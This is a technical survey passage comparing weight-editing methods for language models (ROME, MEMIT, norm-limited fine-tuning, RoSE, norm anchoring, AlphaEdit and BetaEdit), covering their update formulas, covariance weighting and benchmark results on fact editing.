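Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) applied the same update to image classifiers in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. They took a photograph of a police van, replaced the road with snow, and edited one layer so that the key for snowy road produced the value for ordinary road. The edit used only this one example, but it reduced the classifier's errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, while fine-tuning on the same example didn't. On 246 ordinary test images that contained snow, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%, a difference of three images.

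When Santurkar and colleagues dropped the rank-one restriction, the edits corrected far fewer errors. So the restriction limits side effects and also keeps the layer from overfitting the few examples used for the edit. This makes it hard to credit the preservation metric with all of the edits' success. The evaluation also favored the metric, because they computed C from the whole test set, the same images on which they checked overall accuracy.

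Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* that when a new key is unlike anything in the preservation set, C misses part of it, so the update disturbs stored associations. They recommend rank-one editing for repairs such as disabling a planted backdoor, where the training data already included the faulty inputs.

Their argument depends on how one handles C having no inverse. For example, if C = diag(100, 0) and the edited key is (1, 1), the pseudoinverse, which ignores directions where C is zero, gives the update (1, 0), with a mean squared change of 100 on the preservation set. Adding a tiny number to the diagonal of C before inverting gives almost exactly (0, 1), with a change of nearly zero. With this second method, the stored associations are safe, and the risk is to inputs missing from the preservation set.

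### ROME: one fact in a language model

In a GPT model, the second matrix of the feed-forward step is linear, so Meng and colleagues could use the closed formula without a search for the multiples:

ΔW = r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*), where r = v* − W k*

They estimated C from 100,000 keys. They ran whole articles from a May 2020 Wikipedia snapshot through the model and kept the key at every token, so commas and "the" count along with names.

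C cannot protect the rest of what the model knows about the edited subject. The key comes from the last token of the subject's name, before the model has read what the prompt asks. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle opened in" therefore produce the same key at that token, and a new value there affects both. To limit this, ROME's search for v* penalizes the KL divergence between old and new predictions for a prompt of the form "Space Needle is a", but the penalty only partly works. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

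ROME did well for a 2022 method, scoring 99 for generalization and 79 for specificity on GPT-J. The unedited model scored 83 for specificity, and ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that to 10. Fine-tuning with a cap on how far each weight could move also scored 79 for specificity, but only 48 for generalization. The capped method edited a different layer from ROME, so this isn't a clean comparison of metrics, but it gives little reason to think that covariance weighting protected neighboring facts better than a plain size limit did.

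Specificity scores on the zsRE test did not distinguish the editors. All of them scored between 23 and 25, about the same as the unedited model, and Meng and colleagues concluded that the score is insensitive to damage. Fifteen volunteers compared text from ROME with text from the capped fine-tuning for 50 edits. They more often found ROME's text consistent with the new fact, but they also found it somewhat less fluent, a difference that did not show up in the automatic scores.

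### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

With MEMIT, Meng and colleagues replaced the exact constraint with a sum of squared errors over old and new pairs together. This leads to the soft-penalty update with A = C, where K₁ holds the keys of the new facts:

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In the derivation, λC stands for the sum of k kᵀ over every key that the layer stored in training, so λ should be the number of those keys. GPT-J was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, and a λ of that size would shrink any edit to almost nothing. Meng and colleagues instead tune λ, and for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX they raised it from the usual 15,000 to 20,000. As λ increased, specificity and fluency improved, efficacy and generalization fell, and the combined score peaked at around 10,000.

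MEMIT estimates C from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text for GPT-J and 50,000 for GPT-NeoX. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) reports that MEMIT's covariance is usually computed from 44 million keys, which would match 100,000 samples of about 440 tokens each. Collecting that many keys usually takes tens of hours.

C would be invertible with far fewer keys, but the estimate could still be poor. If the keys in GPT-2 XL, which have 6,400 entries each, varied equally in all directions, then according to random-matrix theory the variance estimated from 100,000 independent keys would range from 0.56 to 1.57 times the true value, depending on the direction. With 44 million keys, the range would narrow to between 0.98 and 1.02. Keys from the same article resemble one another, so the real errors are larger. Because the formula inverts C, underestimating the variance in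 a direction makes that direction look safer to change than it is.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J and 6 to 10 in GPT-NeoX. A gradient search first finds the vector z that the subject's last token should have after the last of these layers, L. MEMIT then updates the layers from lowest to highest, running the model again after each update to measure the remaining gap between z and the token's current vector at layer L. The update at layer l aims to close a fraction 1/(L − l + 1) of that gap. In GPT-J the fractions are 1/6, 1/5, and so on, up to 1 at layer 8.

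For a single edit, each layer makes only a fraction s/(s + λ) of the change MEMIT assigns to it, where s = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, and later layers make up some of the shortfall. The average of kᵀC⁻¹k over the reference keys is the trace of C⁻¹C, which equals the number of entries in a key, 16,384 in GPT-J. For an edited key with this average value of s, a layer would make 52% of its assigned change. If every layer did so and nothing else changed, the six layers together would close 79% of the gap, with the first contributing 9 percentage points and the last 23.

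Spreading the edit across layers lowers the penalty but may not lower the damage as much. If the six layers are equally easy to edit, splitting a change into equal parts makes each layer's penalty 1/36 of the original, and the total one sixth. But the layers all add their outputs to the same token vector, and the penalty has no term for the sum of their changes. If the unwanted changes to some other token's vector all point the same way, that vector moves as far as it would in a one-layer edit. In Meng and colleagues' tests, editing more layers improved specificity along with the other scores, so the changes probably don't line up completely in practice.

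In its main result, MEMIT inserted 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J at once. The edited model scored 99 for efficacy, 89 for generalization and 74 for specificity, which had been 84 before the edit. ROME, which made the same edits one after another, ended at about 50 on all three, roughly what choosing at random between the old and new answers would give. Since both methods weight by key covariance, the gap must come from something else, such as solving for all the facts together.

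### What the metric measures

The covariance cost is the squared change in one layer's output vector, averaged over all the tokens of the reference text. ROME's formula makes the consequences easy to work out. For any other key k, the output changes by

ΔW k = a(k) r, where a(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Every token therefore gets a(k) times r, the vector that the edit adds for the Space Needle. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) measures similarity between keys by the numerator of a(k), and argues that this numerator alone determines whether an edit made in one language carries over to another.

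The average of a(k)² over the reference text is 1/s. In GPT-2 XL, where s averages 6,400, editing a key with that average s therefore shifts the layer's output on Wikipedia text by a root-mean-square of 1/80 of the requested change. This average is small, but as many as one token in 6,400, or about one in every 5,000 words, could still change by the full amount.

Those tokens could all belong to one topic, because the average gives rare inputs so little weight. With MEMIT's usual λ of 15,000, a kind of text that makes up less than 1/15,000 of the reference tokens has less total weight than a single edited fact. In a sample of 44 million tokens, this applies to any topic with fewer than about 2,900 tokens. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* describes C as a map of "memory density", with high values in directions that the stored keys use heavily. But the entries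 also depend on the keys' lengths, so one key of length 10 counts as much as a hundred keys of length 1 in the same direction.

The cost also gives an output change the same weight whether or not it affects later layers. This is a serious omission for these editors because r is derived from v*, which gradient descent optimized to make the later layers produce "Paris". When a(k) is large for another landmark, the edit also pushes the model toward "Paris" there, which is the kind of error that specificity tests are designed to detect.

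Kwon and colleagues proved that output weights cancel for an exact edit, so weighting the outputs would not solve this problem. The request determines r, and the metric affects only how much of r each token receives. Minimizing the covariance penalty can therefore give a sensible update even though the penalty can be a poor measure of how much behavior changes, since two edits with equal penalties can do very different amounts of harm.

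The formula uses only the second moments of the keys, so two corpora with the same C give the same update, even if one consists of encyclopedia articles and the other of random strings. It does not account for which tokens carry facts or whether the model predicted the next word correctly.

### What later tests found

We can roughly estimate how many edits this protection can support by assuming that the side effects of separate ROME edits are unrelated. Their mean squares then add up, so N edits with average keys give a total of N/s, relative to the square of one requested change. In GPT-2 XL, where s is 6,400, the typical reference token would have moved as far as one requested change after 6,400 edits.

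Meng and colleagues found problems much earlier than that. ROME, applied sequentially to GPT-J, was already getting worse at 32 edits, where the same estimate gives a typical change of about 4% of a request. A likely reason is that names resemble one another more than they resemble ordinary tokens. The side effects would then concentrate on the keys the model uses to look up facts, which account for a small share of Wikipedia's tokens and so barely affect the average.

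Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) tested the protection more directly in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*. They trained a small transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three separate circles, with facts such as which entity comes two places after another. In each experiment they edited a fact about one circle, gave ROME the facts of a second circle to preserve, and held back the third as a test. When they used ROME to correct facts the model had learned wrongly, recall fell by an average of 22.6 points on the facts it was supposed to preserve and 21.8 points on the held-out facts, so the preservation set made no visible difference.

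The damage also depended on how far the new answer was from the correct one. When Nishi and colleagues replaced a correct answer with the entity next to it on the circle, recall of the preserved facts fell by about 2 points. When the new answer was three places away, recall fell by about 75 points. An exact editor finds the smallest update under its metric that meets the request, but it doesn't limit how large that update can be. A two-layer model may exaggerate the effect because it has little capacity to store facts separately. Still, MEMIT edits that scrambled the order of the months in Llama 3 8B lowered its score on a general reasoning test, and the score fell further when the new answers were more months off.

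After thousands of sequential edits, models lose much more than neighboring facts. Liu and colleagues saw Llama collapse after 2,000 edits, and *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that specificity in GPT-J fell continuously as single MEMIT edits accumulated, although MEMIT forgot almost three times fewer of its earlier edits than ROME. These tests don't separate the effect of the metric from the effect of accumulating edits, and batch editing with the same covariance degrades the model far less. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), however, attributes the damage to the inverse covariance itself and favors replacing C with the identity matrix.

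## Treating all directions alike: norm limits and identity weighting

Replacing C with the identity matrix brings back one of the oldest ideas in fact editing, which is to limit the size of the update. Zhu and colleagues adopted a size limit in 2020 as a substitute for the constraint they really wanted, a bound on the average rise in loss over the n training examples that support the unmodified facts:

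(1/n) Σ [L(x; θ′) − L(x; θ)] ≤ δ

Here L is the loss, and θ and θ′ are the old and new weights. With over a million such examples in one of their datasets, enforcing this constraint took too much computation. But the loss changes continuously with the weights, so a small enough change in the weights can't raise it much. They therefore required only that ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ δ.

### Two ways to measure size

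Zhu and colleagues limited either the Euclidean length of the update (its ℓ2 norm) or the largest change to any single weight (its ℓ∞ norm) to δ. They enforced the limit with projected gradient descent, which takes a normal training step on the new facts and, if the weights have left the permitted region, moves them to the nearest permitted point before the next step. The ℓ2 region is a ball, and projecting onto it shrinks the whole update by one factor. The ℓ∞ region is a box, and projecting onto it clips each weight's change to the range from −δ to δ. With δ = 0.1, the update (0.3, 0.04) becomes about (0.099, 0.013) under the ℓ2 limit and (0.1, 0.04) under the ℓ∞ limit.

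Only the ℓ2 limit treats all directions alike. The ℓ∞ limit confines the update to a box, whose corners are much farther from its center than its faces, so it leaves more room for updates that spread over many weights. One layer of BERT-Base, a model that Zhu and colleagues edited, has about 7 million weights. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.004, an update to that layer can have a Euclidean length of about 10.6 if every weight moves by the full 0.004, but only 0.004 if a single weight moves. Zhu and colleagues found the ℓ∞ limit consistently more stable and used it for their main results.

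### What the limit achieved

BERT fills in blanks in text. T-REx, one of the two benchmarks, has 34,039 facts from Wikipedia, and the editor trains on sentences with the answer blanked out. For example, to change the dancer Natalie Lowe's birthplace from Sydney to London, it trains on a sentence about Lowe's career and then has to complete "Natalie Lowe was born in".

The limit δ controls a trade-off, which is clearest in an experiment where Zhu and colleagues changed 32 facts by training only the first layer of BERT-Base. Before the edit, the model got 28.9% of all the facts right.

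| Largest change allowed per weight | Accuracy on modified facts | Accuracy on unmodified facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.6% | 27.8% |
| 0.002 | 58.1% | 23.5% |
| 0.004 | 71.3% | 17.7% |
| No limit | 75.0% | 0.3% |

The results were better when they first trained the model on the original facts, which raised its accuracy to 50.5%. With the limit, editing only the last layer then gave 77.8% on the modified facts and 43.4% on the rest, compared with 82.5% and 1.1% without it. So a crude limit prevented most of the forgetting, at least for 32 facts. With 512 facts, editing the best single layer gave 72.9% on the modified facts and 21.1% on the rest. On the zsRE benchmark, where they changed up to 2,048 facts, accuracy also fell as the number of edits grew, and it fell more on the unmodified facts.

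Zhu and colleagues also tried training on unmodified facts alongside the modified ones, under the same kind of limit. With 32 facts, this raised accuracy on the unmodified facts by 3 points and lowered it on the modified ones by 3.5. With 512, the results were mixed. They point out that training still favored the modified facts, because it went through them ten times while using only about a tenth of the unmodified examples.

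Enforcing a size limit requires no reference examples, but choosing δ without them is difficult. Zhu and colleagues picked the value that gave the highest average of the two accuracies, which required testing on unmodified facts. An editor without such a test has little basis for choosing δ, and the table shows that doubling it can turn a failed edit into a mostly successful one.

### What a size limit assumes

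An appendix to the same paper shows what the substitution leaves out. Suppose the original weights already minimize the loss on the unmodified facts. A small update Δθ then has no first-order effect on that loss, and the rise is approximately

½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. An ℓ2 limit is equivalent to the original constraint only if H is a multiple of the identity, meaning that the loss is equally sensitive in every direction.

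If H = diag(100, 1), an update of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 when it changes only the first weight and by 0.005 when it changes only the second. Limiting the rise to 0.005 in every direction requires δ = 0.01, although the second weight alone could move ten times as far without exceeding that limit. Any single δ is therefore too loose for sensitive directions, too tight for the others, or both.

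Zhu and colleagues tried to account for sensitivity using a rough estimate of the Fisher information, which they identify with H here. It did no better than the ℓ∞ limit, and they left a proper test to later work.

Sensitivity also varies with depth. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and added vectors to its internal state at various layers. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output, while one added in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. Using the same δ for every layer doesn't account for this difference.

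Direction mattered less in another of Oskin's tests. The harm to the model's predictions grew roughly with the square of the added vector's size, and it hardly changed when the part of the vector inside the space the model normally uses lay along one direction instead of many. This is some evidence for treating a layer's output directions alike, but the test didn't cover the input directions, which are the ones C weights.

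For an exact edit of one fact, we can work out what identity weighting does to other inputs. The update is a multiple of the edited key k*, and any other key k receives this share of the requested change:

k*ᵀk / ‖k*‖²

If the two keys have equal length, the share is the cosine of the angle between them. Identity weighting therefore leaves an input's output unchanged exactly when its key is perpendicular to the edited key. Whether that is enough depends on how much real keys overlap.

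### The 2026 case for the identity

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* argues that the keys that matter hardly overlap and that covariance weighting itself does harm. The paper studies edits that change several facts about one subject, such as Apple's chief executive and headquarters. These facts share a key, so the existing editor MEMIT-Merge searches for a single value vector that makes all the new answers likely. The edited model completes "The CEO of Apple is" correctly, but often fails when a user asks for the same fact in a question with instructions.

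The words before the subject's name differ between the two prompts, so the keys differ slightly too. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the cosine between keys for different phrasings of the same fact was between 0.88 and 0.92. The team then measured two quantities on 200 samples:

- The activation deviation is the length of ΔW k̃ − ΔW k*, where k̃ is the key for the new phrasing. It measures how differently the update acts on the two prompts.
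- The tolerance radius is the length of random noise that the new value vector can absorb before the model stops giving the edited answer reliably.

The tolerance radius averaged 92.9 for single-fact edits but only 23.3 for edits of several facts about one subject. The average deviation was 26.1 with covariance weighting, which exceeds the smaller radius, and 17.4 with identity weighting, which is within it. The paper concludes that C⁻¹ amplifies small differences between phrasings so much that the edit misses its target.

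The toy layer from earlier shows how this could happen. Let C = diag(100, 1), and suppose the edited key is (10, 1) and another phrasing produces (10, 0.5). With identity weighting, the second phrasing receives 99.5% of the requested change. With covariance weighting, it receives only 75%, because the update depends heavily on the second key entry, where the phrasings differ. If the other phrasing produces (9, 1) instead, it receives 90% with identity weighting and 95% with covariance weighting. So covariance weighting amplifies differences in directions where the reference keys are small and dampens them where the reference keys are large.

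The paper's proof doesn't establish which case is typical. It assumes that Kᵀ C⁻¹ δ is close to zero, where K holds the edited keys and δ is the difference between phrasings, and derives a deviation of about ‖C⁻¹δ‖. But the full update also multiplies by R Kᵀ, where R holds the requested changes. Under the same assumption, R Kᵀ C⁻¹ δ is close to zero, so the deviation should be too. The measured deviations are still valid, but this derivation can't explain them. They also differ only by a factor of 1.5, far less than the smallest eigenvalues of C would allow.

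Comparing the deviation with the tolerance radius also has a weakness. When an edit has a single key, the deviation always points along the requested change, so the new phrasing receives too much or too little of that change. Random noise in a space with thousands of dimensions lies almost entirely in other directions, so a model may tolerate a good deal of it and still fail when the edit arrives at reduced strength. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the identity reduced the deviation from 2.6 to 2.2, still above the radius of 1.7, so the identity alone did not meet the paper's own condition.

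The practical results are stronger than the theory. The paper's editing method, RoSE, combines identity weighting with a search for a value vector that works across eight prompt templates. The table gives RoSE's scores when users ask about the edited facts through instructions.

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
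| Qwen2.5-7B | RoSE | 86.7 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT-Merge | 75.1 | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RoSE | 87.3 | 66.9 | 64.8 |

Only part of this gain comes from the identity. When the team put C back and kept the improved search, scores fell but stayed above MEMIT-Merge's.

The score on unrelated facts barely changed, which the paper attributes to the geometry of the keys. On Qwen, keys for different subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.04, so an isotropic update for one subject would apply only about 4% of the requested change to another. The paper therefore calls C redundant.

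Small side effects add up over many edits, though. If the side effects of separate edits are unrelated and all the keys have similar lengths, side effects of 4% of the requested change per edit add up to the size of one full requested change after about 625 edits. On Llama, where the average cosine was 0.11, this takes about 83 edits. RoSE's overall score on Llama dropped from 67.3 after 20 sequential edits to 59.2 after 40, although accumulated overlap is only one possible cause.

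Keys for closely related subjects overlap far more. Those for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a cosine of about 0.5, and an edit attributing the iPhone 16's release to Elon Musk also changed the answer for the iPhone 11. This also happened with covariance weighting, so it isn't a reason to prefer either metric.

### Other subjects and other tokens

Oskin got a very different result from the same substitution. In the small model, Oskin used ROME's formula to make a target token more likely after a given key, then replaced C⁻¹ with the identity. The edit still worked, and the target ranked fifth among all possible next tokens. But it also promoted the target everywhere else in the text, about seventy times as far as the edit with C⁻¹ did. Oskin concludes that the covariance term keeps a rank-one edit specific.

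The two results are compatible because they concern different inputs. The locality test for RoSE uses prompts about other subjects, whereas Oskin looked at ordinary text, where most tokens are not the last token of a name. Two subject keys can be perpendicular to each other while both overlap with the keys for commas and common words.

In the following example, each metric protects inputs that the other leaves exposed. Suppose the edited subject has the key (1, 1), another subject has the perpendicular key (1, −1), and every ordinary token has the key (1, 0). If ordinary tokens make up 98% of the preservation set and each subject makes up 1%, then C = diag(1, 0.02).

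| Weighting | Update | Change at the other subject | Change at ordinary tokens | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.255 |
| Covariance | (0.02, 0.98) | −0.96 | 0.02 | 0.020 |

Here the identity would do better on a test of other subjects, while C would do much better on a test of running text. Real keys have thousands of entries, so covariance weighting can protect ordinary tokens without disturbing other subjects this badly. RoSE's near-equal locality scores suggest that it usually does.

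The models also differ. In Oskin's model, each key entry is the output of GELU, a smooth activation function that returns small negative values for moderately negative inputs. About 60% of the inputs fell below −0.75, so most key entries are slightly negative or close to zero, which gives different keys a common component. Qwen and Llama multiply the activation function's output by a second factor that can be positive or negative, which may remove much of this component. Identity weighting could therefore harm ordinary text less in Qwen than it did in Oskin's model. Testing this would require editing the same model with both weightings and scoring each edited version on ordinary text as well as unrelated facts.

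Until then, the low cosine between subjects is a reason to expect little damage to other subjects from a small batch of edits, but it does not justify dropping C when the rest of the text matters.

### Weight growth in sequential editing

A limit on each edit doesn't limit the total change to the weights. If each edit may move the weights by up to δ from where the last one left them, 10,000 edits may move them by up to 10,000δ. The limit could instead apply to the distance from the original weights, but then all the edits together could move the weights by at most δ.

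Identity weighting doesn't prevent this growth either. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, give an exact formula for a single identity-weighted edit:

‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k*‖²

The edit replaces only the part of W that acts on k* and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, so the squared lengths of the two parts add as in Pythagoras' theorem. For example, a layer with weights (2, 0) returns 2 for the key (1, 1). Raising this output to 3 changes the weights to (2.5, 0.5), and their squared length goes from 4 to 4 + (9 − 4)/2 = 6.5. The norm of the matrix therefore grows whenever the new value vector is longer than the old one.

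The new value is longer than the old one on average, and the gap widens as editing continues. A larger matrix produces larger values, and the gradient search finds new values that are larger still. The measured squared length of both old and new values rose roughly linearly with the squared size of the matrix, but more steeply for the new ones. Each edit therefore multiplies the squared size by a factor slightly above one, so it grows exponentially. At a factor of 1.001, for instance, it would double about every 700 edits. MEMIT's weights in Llama-3 and GPT-J did grow roughly exponentially, and edit success fell as they grew.

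This need not contradict the linear bound that *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* proves for editors that ignore earlier edits, because the proof assumes a fixed limit on the size of each requested change. Liu and colleagues note in the paper that this limit can rise with the weights, so the explosive growth they saw near collapse is compatible with the bound.

Norm anchoring breaks the feedback by fixing the length of the new value. The editor first makes trial edits on the original model and records the typical length τ of the value vectors. It then rescales every new value vector to length τ without changing its direction. If the matrix grows, the old values become longer than τ, so replacing them shrinks the matrix again. The expected size of the weights therefore stays bounded, however many edits follow.

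The change takes one line of code and barely affects single edits. Over 1,000 separate edits, efficacy stayed the same for MEMIT and rose by one point for AlphaEdit. The difference appears in long runs, such as the full CounterFact dataset of 20,877 edits, applied one at a time to Llama3-8B:

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7 | 9 | 90 |
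| MEMIT | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| AlphaEdit | 66 | 59 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning | 69 | 62 | 41 |
| Norm anchoring | 98 | 83 | 60 |

MEMIT's scores match those from choosing between the old and new answers at random. The anchored editor kept its edits and much of the model's general language ability, but specificity still fell by 30 points.

The sequential rule that reproduces batch editing controls growth differently, by fitting all the edits so far relative to the original weights. Liu and colleagues prove that the size of the result stays below a bound that doesn't depend on the number of edits. In Qwen3-8B, the norms of the five edited layers rose by 4% to 25% from the 1,000th edit to the 10,000th, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. The guarantee requires the keys and requested changes to stay fixed, so it doesn't fully cover editors like MEMIT, in which an update to one layer alters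 the keys of the next.

Other remedies trim each update after computing it, for example by setting its smallest entries to zero. The weights still grow in the same pattern as they do with the underlying editor. When Liu and colleagues added four of these remedies to a version of AlphaEdit that ignores earlier edits, they delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

A stable weight norm is still a poor measure of unchanged behavior. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same norm but respond to entirely different inputs. Anchoring also helped some editors much more than others. It moved MEMIT's collapse on Llama from 400 edits to 1,500, and AlphaEdit's from 4,000 to beyond 21,000. Both used the same anchoring rule, so the directions in which an editor changes the weights must matter too.

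## Forbidding directions outright: AlphaEdit's null-space projection

AlphaEdit restricts updates to directions that leave the layer's output unchanged on every reference key, and searches among them for a good fit to the new facts. This is meant to remove the trade-off in covariance weighting, where an editor can accept more damage to the reference keys in return for a better fit. Fang and colleagues argue that earlier editors accepted too much damage.

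### How AlphaEdit computes an edit

The editor first collects the reference keys, taken from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, as the columns of a matrix K₀. An update ΔW is permitted if ΔW K₀ = 0. Because K₀ has so many columns, Fang and colleagues work instead with K₀K₀ᵀ, which has one row and one column for each key entry and equals the key covariance C times the number of keys. The condition ΔW K₀K₀ᵀ = 0 permits the same updates. If a row x of the update satisfies x K₀K₀ᵀ = 0, then ‖x K₀‖² = x K₀K₀ᵀ xᵀ = 0, so x K₀ is zero too.

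The editor next computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are perpendicular directions in key space. Each one's eigenvalue measures how large the reference keys are along it. The editor discards every eigenvector whose eigenvalue exceeds a threshold, puts the others into the columns of a matrix Û, and forms the projector P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a key by P keeps the part along the retained directions and removes the rest.

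The editor then writes the update as ΔW = D P and chooses D to minimize

‖D P K₁ − R‖² + ‖D P K_p‖² + λ ‖D P‖²

Here K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, R the requested changes, and K_p the keys of all facts edited earlier. The first term measures how far the edit falls short of the request, and the second penalizes changes to earlier edits. The third is an isotropic penalty, which Fang and colleagues added for stable convergence. There is no longer a term for the reference keys, since the projection is supposed to protect them. The solution is

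ΔW = R K₁ᵀ P (K_p K_pᵀ P + K₁ K₁ᵀ P + λ I)⁻¹

The paper's formula has λ = 1, though Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, use 10. For one fact and no earlier edits, the update simplifies to

ΔW = r (P k*)ᵀ / (‖P k*‖² + λ)

and it delivers the share ‖P k*‖² / (‖P k*‖² + λ) of the requested change r.

In their main test, Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

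| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
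| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

On six general language tasks, Llama edited with AlphaEdit also kept roughly its original scores through 3,000 edits, while its scores with the other editors were falling toward zero after 2,000.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced AlphaEdit's three CounterFact scores on all three models to within about a point. But the edited models often wrote incoherent text, which these scores don't measure. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits or a fault in the released code caused the incoherence. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed to write the new facts into Phi-3 (efficacy 49) and Gemma-2 (efficacy 45).

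Fang and colleagues credit the projection, a single line of code, with an average improvement of 36.7%. But the comparison with MEMIT doesn't isolate the projection's effect, because AlphaEdit's formula not only adds P but also replaces MEMIT's covariance penalty K₀K₀ᵀ with the size penalty λI.

### What an exact null space guarantees

If ΔW K₀ = 0 exactly, the layer returns its old output for every reference key, however large the update and however many edits follow. This also holds for any weighted sum of reference keys. If K₀ includes the key of every token in a passage, the later layers receive the same inputs as before, so the model's predictions on that passage don't change.

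The edit can still change the output for any other key that has a part outside the span of the reference keys. It changes the edited key's output only through P k*, the part of that key outside the span. When P k* is shorter, the same change requires a larger update, which increases the risk to other keys.

Suppose C = diag(100, 0) in the toy layer, and we want to raise the output by 1 on the key (10, 1). The only permitted update is (0, 1). This update changes the output on (0, 3), the key we imagined computer code producing, by 3, which is three times the requested change. The isotropic update, (10, 1)/101, would change it by about 0.03.

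If the edited key is a weighted sum of reference keys, P k* is zero and no permitted update can change its value. In real models C is usually invertible, so this is true of every key. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that the exact null space then contains only the zero update. An editor that enforced ΔW K₀ = 0 exactly therefore could not edit anything.

### What a threshold changes

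AlphaEdit can make edits because it treats small eigenvalues as zero. The paper gives a threshold of 0.01, while the released code uses 0.02, according to Sugawara and Okada. If the threshold τ applies to the eigenvalues of C, every permitted update satisfies

tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) ≤ τ ‖ΔW‖²

The left side is the average squared change in output on the reference keys. It is zero for an update of any size if the null space is exact, but with a threshold it can grow in proportion to the squared size of the update. Protecting the reference keys then depends on the size penalty, which keeps the update small.

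A threshold also ignores differences among the directions it retains. Dividing the earlier covariance diag(100, 1) by 10,000 gives diag(0.01, 0.0001). Both eigenvalues are below the 0.02 threshold, so P is the identity, and for the key (1, 1) AlphaEdit splits the change evenly between the two weights. Covariance weighting would favor the second weight and, as before, have about 25 times less effect on the reference keys than the even split.

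Liu and colleagues measured AlphaEdit's total change to the outputs on the reference keys in Llama-3-8B over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits. The change kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's, although MEMIT doesn't forbid any directions.

Their own editor, BetaEdit, restores the covariance penalty inside the projection. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the matrix that defines the null space and recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits. (*EvoEdit* (2025) also updates the null space during editing.) After BetaEdit applied 5,000 edits one at a time, the new answer was the model's top prediction for 89% of edits on Llama and 90% on Qwen3-4B. Without the restored penalty, both figures were zero. On GPT-J, however, the figure was 96.6% with the penalty and 95.9% without it.

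MEMIT did better in the same experiments than in the original comparison, at least on Llama. Liu and colleagues gave every closed-form editor a term for earlier edits. After 5,000 CounterFact edits on Llama, MEMIT had an efficacy of 87% and AlphaEdit had 0%. On GPT-J the order was reversed, with 75% for MEMIT and 96% for AlphaEdit. I don't think these numbers support a simple ranking of the two metrics.

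Suresh and Hariharan also found that AlphaEdit's protection fails after many edits. At 5,000 edits, efficacy, generalization and specificity were all close to 50 on each of the four models they tested. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. The timing of the collapse is less certain, because GPT-J's efficacy was back at 98 after 10,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out an evaluation error.

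### Removing the projector

*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests the projection more directly by switching it off on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 975 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The paper then proposes an editor that weights each parameter by its Fisher information.

They first found that only a few dozen of Llama's 14,336 eigenvalues exceeded the default threshold, so the projector P was almost the identity matrix, with diagonal entries near one and all others near zero. The projectors for the other edited layers and the other models were similar.

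They then ran AlphaEdit with and without P for a range of values of λ. Over most of the range, the two versions had nearly identical efficacy, generalization and specificity. Changing λ had a far larger effect than removing P. At λ = 10⁻⁵, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude during the run and the scores collapsed. At 10⁻⁴, the updates still spiked in size occasionally, and at 10⁻³ and above they stayed bounded.

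The exact strength of the penalty matters much less once the updates are bounded. The table gives the average of the three scores for AlphaEdit with its projector.

| λ | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| 0.1 | 88.5 | 77.3 | 83.0 |
| 0.01 | 88.5 | 77.1 | 83.0 |
| 0.001 | 88.5 | 75.8 | 83.1 |

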